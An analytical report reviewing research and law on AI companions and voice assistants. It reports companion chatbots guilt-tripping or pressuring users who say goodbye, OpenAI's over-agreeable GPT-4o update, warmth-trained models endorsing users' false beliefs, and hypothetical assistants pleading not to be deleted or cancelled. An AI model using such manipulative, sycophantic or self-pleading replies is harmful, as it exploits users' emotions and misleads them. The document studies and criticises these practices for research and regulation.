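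This new analysis uses data from the same 981 people as the MIT and OpenAI trial, so it is not independent confirmation. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who discussed personal topics every day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

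The researchers assigned topics at random, so comparing topics gives better evidence of cause than the link with time of use. But participants only reported what they would prefer, and may not have confided in their friends any less. Shi and colleagues also describe the chatbot as having no special emotional design, but about a third of participants talked to the engaging voice, which was instructed to foster "a deep sense of empathy and connection".

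People given personal topics moved furthest towards AI as a confidant, but they scored no higher on dependence than people who chose their own topics, and slightly lower in the main regression. A person might come to prefer an assistant for certain conversations without feeling that they need it. A dependence questionnaire would not detect that change, even though it could matter to the person's friends.

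Shi and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, and address changes over months as well as harm in a single conversation. The evidence supports the first proposal more directly than the second, because the trial used ordinary ChatGPT but lasted only four weeks.

### Replika users before and after

The study covering the longest period is *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Aalto University in Finland. The team collected the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum, so only one of the two years covers known involvement with Replika.

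The researchers matched these users with three comparison groups whose earlier posts were similar. One group had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, one about voice assistants such as Alexa, and one about neither. Software flagged language typical of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts, and the researchers compared the change in how often each group used it.

The share of Replika users' posts containing lonely language rose by about half a percentage point relative to all three comparison groups, and the share containing language about suicide rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The published figures suggest that lonely language barely changed among Replika users and fell in the comparison groups. If so, the relative increase arose mainly because the other groups became less lonely.

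Replika may not be the reason, because people often look for a companion after a bereavement or a break-up, and matching on earlier posts cannot account for a loss that happens just as someone starts using the app. The posts also cover early 2023, when Replika's removal of erotic role-play left many users grieving. People who join a forum about AI companions are also likely to write more about relationships and loneliness because those are the forum's subjects.

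Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One, whose partner had died, had created a celebrity character with a positive outlook like the partner's. Others valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, and some had come to rely on their companions or withdrawn from people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, "Over time, people stop reaching out." The Reddit data only partly support this. Replika users replied to other people relatively less than the chatbot and voice-assistant groups did, but no less than general Reddit users.

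The study compared Replika users with Alexa and Google Assistant users, but it did not separate Replika users who spoke to their companions from those who typed. It therefore does not test the effect of an expressive voice.

### Separating reliance from harm

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, propose recording how a person relies on an AI companion separately from the effects on that person. They call reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the person's independence. They use "relational harm" for bad effects, such as damage to a friendship or growing isolation.

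The study used 114 written transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, with pure role-play removed. At least one of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Observable harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). A law that treated every sign of reliance as harm would therefore apply to many people who show no evidence of harm.

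The true rate of harm could be higher, because harm appears in a transcript only if the user mentions it, and someone who stops seeing friends may never tell the chatbot. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a relationship developing.

Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. A provider could use such a detector to suggest a break or refer a user to support. The provider would then be analysing intimate conversations for signs of distress, and some of its conclusions could be health data under the GDPR.

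### Why the figures for dependence differ so much

These studies produce figures that range from a fraction of one percent to almost two-thirds, largely because they count different things.

| Source | Medium | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text and voice, compared | Average agreement with five statements about need and distress | 1.45 out of 5 after one week |
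| OpenAI | ChatGPT, with no breakdown by medium | Weekly users who may be attached at the expense of the rest of their lives | 0.15% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Text only | Agreement with a statement about feeling attached | Up 33 percentage points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Written transcripts from companion apps | Conversations with at least one sign of overreliance | 63.2% |

OpenAI's figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, including people who only wanted a recipe, and uses a strict threshold. Nguyen and colleagues' figure covers people who had chosen a companion app and volunteered their conversations, and it includes anyone whose transcript contained even one sign. Both figures could be accurate. Legal duties to limit dependence, such as those in some US states and China, will be hard to enforce unless the law or a regulator specifies which of these measures a company must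 use.

Questionnaires come closest to measuring dependence in the usual sense because they include questions about distress at separation from the assistant. None of these studies took the assistant away to measure the effect, and none tested video.

### Relief from loneliness

Other experiments have found that chatbots help. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness more than other common technological remedies and control conditions did, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. One reader of the paper, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, said the relief was "on par with human interactions". Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, this research compared chatbots with alternatives, so it is better evidence that the chatbot itself caused the improvement.

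*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Those who talked to Replika became less lonely than those who received standard psychological support, and the difference was present after one, three and five months. The Replika users also became less socially anxious and more confident with other people, whereas critics expect such users to withdraw.

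By contrast, PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports on a paper in *Psychological Science* that found loneliness might grow over time among people who turn to chatbots when they feel lonely. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. A student with almost no company may spend an hour with Replika instead of an hour alone, and get some practice at conversation. If the hour replaces a phone call to a friend, it may be just as comforting that evening but leave the friendship a little weaker. Companies can also influence the effect through design, for instance by making it hard for users to end a conversation.

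## Experiments on manipulation and misplaced trust, 2025 to 2026

An app can make a conversation hard to end by responding to a goodbye with an attempt to make the user feel guilty, pressure to stay, or a hint of something interesting to come. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how often companion apps do this and whether it keeps people talking.

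### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. In three collections of real conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it could exceed half among people who had exchanged many messages. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, so a companion app can evidently manage without these tactics. The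 average for the other five was 37.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match its own counts.)

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by asking 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, presented as coming from a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

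| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
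| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The experiments did not include the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3%.

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is for messages, and it looks so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. Losing that much time on one evening is a small harm to one user, and on its own it would fall well short of the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. The extra time could still be valuable to a company with millions of users.

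The hint kept people writing by making them curious, while the other replies mainly provoked annoyed or corrective messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they were polite about it. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too," after it had pleaded with them.

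The hint kept people longest and was among the replies they minded least. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit the app. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to identify replies that went too far would therefore drop the clingy ones and keep the hint. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the same research for a webinar, reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

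Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. This limits the experiment, because someone with a train to catch might ignore the same reply. The experiment also doesn't show how people respond to a companion they have used for a year. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five-minute and 15-minute conversations, so the tactic needs hardly any prior relationship. Guilt, however, might work better on someone who is already attached. The researchers also could not tell whether developers had written these tactics into the chatbots' instructions or the models had learned them in training.

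These experiments were all conducted in text. Saying "Please don't leave, I need you!" in a trembling voice might make the message more effective, or it might make more people find it creepy.

### Persuasion in text, in speech and with a face

A chatbot can also change what people believe or buy without manipulating them, for example by giving good arguments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person is free to weigh, in the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In their view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and whether it also leaves them worse off is a separate question.

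One study measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, either discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model by text or read information cards about it. Two versions of the model had a hidden goal, one with instructions to use manipulative techniques and one with instructions not to deceive anyone. The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. An auditor who counts these techniques in transcripts will therefore learn how an assistant treats its users, but not how much it influences them.

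Text chatbots are already strong persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults who discussed politics with GPT-4o changed their opinions 41% more than those who read a single message from it. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, whereas almost none remained after a week in OpenAI's 2024 test of political persuasion by voice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) report that AI systems were more persuasive than people, including professional canvassers and championship debaters, in a study of 18,978 conversations.

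The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could supply quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speeds and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A voice assistant has a similar limit, because speech delivers an argument more slowly than a screen can display it. Speaking might therefore make an assistant less effective in a debate, even if it makes the assistant more pleasant to talk to.

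Several experiments have tested persuasion by voice, but few of them compare it with text:

- *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI persuaded people more than control dialogues did, in both text and audio. The audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript, and the system converted their speech to text before the model replied. The model could not have responded to their tone.
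- Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. In two conditions the model argued for a fixed position, and in a third it had no position to argue. Opinions moved in favour of feminism in the third condition too. An assistant may thus influence people on a subject without anyone having instructed it to.
- *The Sound of Persuasion* describes phone calls in which AI voices tried to change the political views of 4,300 people. The researchers gave every caller the same instructions and varied only whether the voice sounded male or female. Overall this made no difference, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

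The last of these experiments best isolates the effect of voice itself, and it suggests that the effect depends on what the voice is saying and what listeners expect from that kind of speaker. It did not compare a sympathetic voice with a flat one.

The best comparison with text comes from *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), which randomly assigned people to talk with one of four avatars (a beluga whale, a likeness of Greta Thunberg, a likeness of Emma Watson or a generic human), to talk with a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. Immediately afterwards, people in each avatar group chose more sustainable products than people in the text group. The four avatar groups did not differ significantly from one another, so neither fame nor a human face seems to have been necessary. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a face from that of the rest of the avatar interface. Choosing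 a greener product on a screen is also easier than, for example, giving up a subscription.

Commercial influence in AI conversations depends heavily on the set-up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books. The share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% across conditions, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random.

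None of these experiments varied whether an assistant adapted to the listener's mood. They make it plausible that an emotionally responsive assistant could sell things to people when they are sad, but they do not measure how much the sadness, or the assistant's response to it, would increase sales.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-agreeable model

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it soon described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

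OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse.

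OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm their suspicion, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the update. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat personality problems as reasons to block a release. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

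The episode is a real case of preference training making a model too agreeable. It also shows a problem with using customer satisfaction as a safeguard, since testing the update on more users would probably have produced more approval because people like being agreed with. OpenAI gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people had acted on its encouragement, so the size of the harm is unknown.

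### Warmer models make more mistakes

OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes it hard to know what caused the problem. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute varied only the warmth of a model's replies and measured the effect on accuracy. They released the results as a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published them in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

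Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The rewritten replies had more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five models, ranging from a small open model to GPT-4o itself, on these replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

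| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised these rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points, controlling for model and task. The abstract's higher figure of 10 to 30 points probably reflects the harder conditions described next.

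Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question. When the user said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

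To test whether any extra training might damage a model, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests as often as before. A company running only the usual tests might therefore miss the rise in errors. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

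Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. This is relevant to businesses that rent a voice model and set its style with written instructions.

The study does not prove that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy. The researchers suggest that models may learn the trade-off from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. They also suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might avoid it. Skilled therapists provide such examples. Commercial developers may already use more careful methods than the study did, and perhaps few people combine a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question in one message.

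The warmth in this study was also only in the wording. In a chained voice assistant, a gentle synthetic voice could read out an accurate answer without changing it. A speech-to-speech model produces its words and delivery together, so training it to sound kinder could plausibly make it less accurate as well, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

### Human-like voices and misplaced trust

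Evidence suggests that people trust a warm assistant more, which could make its extra errors more damaging. A Pennsylvania State University study found that users put more trust in an AI's information when the chatbot talks in a lively, friendly and human-like way, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Чем человечнее разговаривает чат-бот, тем легче люди верят его ошибкам* ("The more human a chatbot sounds, the more easily people believe its mistakes", 2026).

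Voices and faces seem to have a similar effect. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disclosed more to human-like systems and complied with them more readily. They also cite a 2014 experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. A good self-driving system may deserve that trust, but the trust is misplaced when it comes from the voice and would be just as strong if the car drove badly.

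In the earlier example, a man asks a calm, kind voice whether he can take two medicines together. If developers made the assistant warmer, he might be more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to check it. The two effects come from separate experiments, so nobody should simply multiply them, but both increase the chance that he accepts a wrong answer without ringing the pharmacist.

Some listeners do not realize that a voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in 2025 that people correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. Listeners mistook a cloned voice for the person it imitated in about 80% of cases. The study used recordings, whereas a live conversation gives other clues, such as odd timing, but less opportunity to think about them. The difficulty of recognizing a synthetic voice matters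 a good deal to someone who answers the phone, but hardly at all to someone who opens ChatGPT, because they already know they are using an AI.

### Does it help to say "this is an AI"?

Many chatbot laws rely on a notice that the user is talking to a machine. The best evidence that such a notice can change behaviour comes from a field experiment published in 2019, in which Xueming Luo and colleagues had a chatbot make sales calls to customers of a financial company. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as much as experienced human staff. When it told customers at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

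A notice that a chatbot is an AI gives much less information to people who chose to talk to one. Participants in the goodbye experiment knew that Jessie, the companion chatbot, was an AI, but its manipulative replies still kept them chatting. Those who wrote back politely were following the ordinary manners of a goodbye despite the notice.

Labeling messages as AI-written does not always make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans messages on public policy, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference to how persuasive they were. This is not so surprising, because the quality of an argument does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

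Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned that an AI had written them. Telling users that an assistant is an AI might therefore weaken its emotional influence and also reduce the comfort it gives.

These experiments tested first encounters or single messages. Attachment grows over weeks, and a person who has dismissed the same notice every evening for months may no longer pay attention to it. The MIT and OpenAI trial cannot show whether reminders reduce dependence, because everyone in it knew they were using ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would have to give repeated reminders to some regular users but not others, and follow both groups. They should also check whether reminders upset people who are already lonely. So far, there is good evidence that a notice prevents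 people from mistaking a machine for a human, but little evidence that it prevents attachment to something they know is a machine.

### Can care deceive someone who knows it is simulated?

Some critics argue that a sympathetic assistant deceives its users even when they know it is an AI. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of Sherry Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy*, Gleick tells readers that the chatbot is lying to them.

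When a friend's voice softens, it is a sign that the friend is concerned and may worry about you tomorrow or drive across town to help. People have learned to respond to such signs quickly, without first reasoning about whether they are genuine. An assistant produces the same signs because its developers trained it to, but there is no friend behind them who will do any of these things. Users may correctly believe that they are talking to software and still feel cared for and act accordingly, because the belief does not correct the false impression in the feeling.

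Gleick's example is the evolutionary theorist Richard Dawkins, who held long conversations with Anthropic's Claude and came to think of it as a friend. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, it answered that it did not know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". Dawkins later told it that it was conscious, whether it knew this or not. He knew the philosophical literature and certainly knew that Claude was software, but this did not stop him from seeing it as a friend. The example does not fit the argument well, though, because Dawkins changed his mind about what Claude was, rather than feeling cared for by something he believed to be empty. Whether he was wrong depends on open questions about consciousness.

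The polite goodbyes are a better example. After a 15-minute chat, those participants treated the chatbot as someone with feelings to consider, though there is no sign that they had adopted any theory about machine minds.

Consent is a good answer to critics who say all simulated sympathy is wrong, but it covers only what someone has agreed to. People cry at films without being deceived, and a lonely adult who knows the facts may choose a companion app in the same spirit. But filmgoers who agree to be moved by a story would feel cheated if the film used their emotion to get them to renew a membership. Similarly, a user who agrees to a friendly voice has not agreed that the company may use it to keep them from going to bed. They may not even know that it could, since they can't see the company's training goals in conversation.

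*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial, concludes that emotional support from an AI is better only when people choose it. This favours the defenders of consent, since choice seems to make the support more valuable. But people also drift towards preferring AI as a confidant when they have not chosen the support. That is a difficulty for the defenders of consent, because people whose preferences drift in this way never had a chance to agree or refuse.

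The other reply is that comfort is valuable whatever its source. Some of the experiments on loneliness found real relief, and it would be strange to tell a widower that his better evening did not count because software was responsible. Critics can accept this and still ask whether the comfort required the assistant to pretend it had feelings. A calm voice, patience and a sensible question at two in the morning can all help without any claim about what the assistant feels. The assistant can say "That sounds exhausting" about the user's day, but its maker has no good grounds for having it say "I missed you", which is a claim about the assistant itself.

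The argument about deception is therefore strongest against assistants that claim to have needs and affections, and weak against those that only speak gently. Much ordinary politeness falls between the two. Most people will take "I'm sorry to hear that" from an assistant as a convention, as they do from a stranger at a counter.

### Two replies to a sad user

Suppose a user says in a flat voice, late at night, that they have had an awful day and are going to bed. One assistant lowers its voice and says, "I'm sorry it was such a bad day. Sleep well." Another lowers its voice in the same way but says, "Already? I've waited all day for you, and I hate to think of us both alone tonight."

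Both assistants detect the user's sadness and change their tone in response, so a rule against detecting or responding to emotion would treat them alike. But the first accepts the user's decision to go to bed, while the second uses the user's low mood to try to reverse that decision. It makes the user feel guilty and says it has been waiting, which its makers have no reason to believe.

Adapting to a mood becomes manipulation when the assistant uses the mood to get around a person's judgment about what to do. A practical test is whether the reply would still work if the assistant explained it. An assistant could say "I'm speaking softly because you sound sad" without losing the effect. Admitting "I said I'd be alone because you sound sad, and that makes people stay" would end the conversation, because the reply works only while the user does not see the reason for it. This fits the distinction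 that Akbulut and colleagues make, since rational persuasion has open goals and still works when people examine it. The test also allows persuasion that is good for people, such as urging a sad user to ring their sister and giving the reasons.

The test is harder to apply to a reply such as "Do you want to tell me about it?" A kind friend might ask this, and so might a system whose developers had found that the question adds four minutes to a session. One sentence in a transcript is not enough to tell the two apart. The rest of the conversation is more informative, especially whether the assistant accepts a second goodbye. So are the company's records of what it rewarded in training and which version it chose to release.

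The test also misses some bad replies. If a user says that their friends must all hate them, a warm assistant might agree that it sounds that way. The assistant would not be steering the user towards anything, and its maker might gain nothing, but the user would believe something false because a kind voice had confirmed it. This is a failure of accuracy, and a company would need different tests to detect it than it uses to detect guilt-tripping.

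## Existing consumer protection and liability law put to use, 2023 to 2026

A company whose assistant makes people feel guilty about leaving may be breaking laws much older than voice assistants. General consumer law bans businesses from misleading customers or pressing them into decisions, whatever technology they use. A regulator therefore does not have to decide whether a product is a companion chatbot or an emotion recognition system, but it must prove what the company did and how that affected people. People who are injured can also sue for compensation under liability law.

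### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needs to prove only one of them.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect people's decisions about the product, such as whether to buy it. If a company aims its product at a group such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that any particular customer believed the claim.

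Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, emotional distress alone ordinarily does not count, but a risk to health can. Feeling guilty after closing an app is probably not a substantial injury, but becoming seriously depressed may be.

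Users cannot sue under Section 5, though most states have similar laws that let them. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

A 2010 federal law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges and allows penalties even for a first violation. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The case involved web pages and buttons, but an assistant that handles cancellations by voice has to meet the same requirement.

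### The EU directive and the UK's 2024 Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans unfair practices in general and misleading and aggressive ones in particular, and lists practices that are always unfair.

Under the general ban, an authority must show that a practice falls short of the care and honesty people can reasonably expect from a business, and that it materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour or is likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Keeping a subscription is such a decision, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance also includes continuing to use a free service. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the directive does not require significant harm.

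The authority normally judges the effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. That standard seems to suit someone comparing products better than someone talking to an AI companion late at night. But in a 2024 case about loans sold together with insurance, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

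The authority assesses a practice from the perspective of the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the business could reasonably have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The directive does not mention loneliness or grief. Under the Commission's guidance, which does not bind courts, the directive's list is illustrative and vulnerability can depend on a person's situation. A company whose assistant singles out users who sound sad would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen their vulnerability.

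A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs consumers' freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure. An authority can consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and whether it put up disproportionate barriers to ending a contract.

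The UK replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The Act keeps the average consumer and material distortion tests, but under it, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, which describes a recently bereaved user better than "infirmity" or "credulity". The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

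### A plea at the moment of cancellation

Suppose a companion app costs $10 a month. A user says in a flat, tired voice that they want to cancel. The assistant replies in a trembling voice that it will be so lonely without them, then offers a $20 plan with longer conversations, which the user accepts.

The FTC could argue that "I'll be lonely" is a false claim, since the company has no good grounds for saying that its software feels lonely. The company would reply that a reasonable adult knows they are talking to an AI and does not take the remark literally. That reply is strong because deception law mainly concerns false beliefs, and a user can be moved by a plea without believing it.

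An omission may be easier to prove. Most users probably do not expect the sadness in their voice to affect what a company tries to sell them, and many would want to know. If the company does not disclose this, the FTC could argue that the omission is misleading and material. The company could answer this argument with a prominent notice, but telling users that the assistant adapts its offers to their mood might put them off the product.

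An unfairness claim does not depend on what the user believed. The extra $10 a month is a small loss for one person but could be substantial across many. The company would argue that the user could easily have avoided the loss by repeating the request, and that the longer conversations are worth the money. The FTC's case would be stronger if the assistant pleaded several times, or if users had no other way to cancel.

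In the EU, an authority could argue that the plea was undue influence, because the assistant controlled the cancellation process and used the user's low mood to apply pressure. The authority would not have to prove a large loss or a false belief. If the user had said that their husband died last week, the company might also have exploited a serious misfortune. A bad day at work would probably not be serious enough. The directive requires the company to be aware of the misfortune, and lawyers could dispute whether it is aware of something that only its software has processed.

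The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. An assistant that says "They'll delete me if you leave" is making a similar appeal, but it is not the trader and has no livelihood, so a court might not accept the comparison.

### Proving what the assistant did

A regulator would first have to show that the assistant was responding to sadness when it pleaded with a user not to cancel. If the company stores emotion labels such as "sad", its records may be enough. But a speech-to-speech model may produce no labels, and a transcript would include the plea but not the user's tone of voice. The regulator could instead play the assistant the same request to cancel hundreds of times, in sad and neutral voices, and compare the replies. If the assistant pleaded much more often after the sad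 recordings, the company could hardly claim that the user's mood was irrelevant. The regulator would have to test the version that was in use at the time, which the company may have replaced.

Next, the regulator would need evidence that the plea changed people's decisions. Companies often have this evidence because they compare different versions of a product before choosing one. For example, if 100,000 users who sound sad ask to cancel, 10,000 might change their minds when the assistant simply confirms the cancellation, and 16,000 when it pleads. Provided the plea drives nobody away, it accounts for 6,000 of those who stay. At $20 a month each, those 6,000 pay the company $120,000 a month.

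That comparison would give a regulator good evidence of material distortion or injury. It would be much less useful to one user suing alone, because 10,000 of the 16,000 would have stayed anyway. The chance that the plea made the difference for any one of the 16,000 is 6,000 ÷ 16,000, or 37.5%, and a US civil claimant generally has to show a chance above 50%. The user would need further evidence, such as a message telling a friend that they felt too guilty to leave.

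| What the regulator must show | Evidence that would help | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plea or the silence about mood was misleading (US) | A survey of what users understood | Users knew they were talking to an AI |
| Users could not reasonably avoid the loss (US) | Records of how many requests it took to cancel | They could have asked again |
| The plea distorted decisions (EU) | A comparison with users who heard no plea | They stayed because they liked the offer |
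| The company applied pressure (EU) | Training goals, instructions and tests with sad voices | A sympathetic tone is not pressure |

The company might also argue that pleading with users to stay hurts its business, since guilt-inducing replies made people more inclined to quit in the goodbye experiments. This defence would fail if the company's own tests had shown that such replies made sad users less inclined to quit. Regulators in both the US and the EU can demand records of those tests.

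### The FTC's cases and inquiries

Most of the FTC's AI cases have involved false claims about what a product could do. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites DoNotPay, which compared its "robot lawyer" to a human professional, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of its software for detecting AI-written text. Such claims are relatively easy to test. A company that advertised an assistant as able to hear how its users really feel would need evidence for that claim, and research on emotion detection suggests it would struggle to provide it.

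In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised settlement orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over "Active Listening", a marketing service that supposedly used conversations picked up by smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms had deceived customers by falsely claiming to offer this service, so the case did not decide when real eavesdropping would be unlawful.

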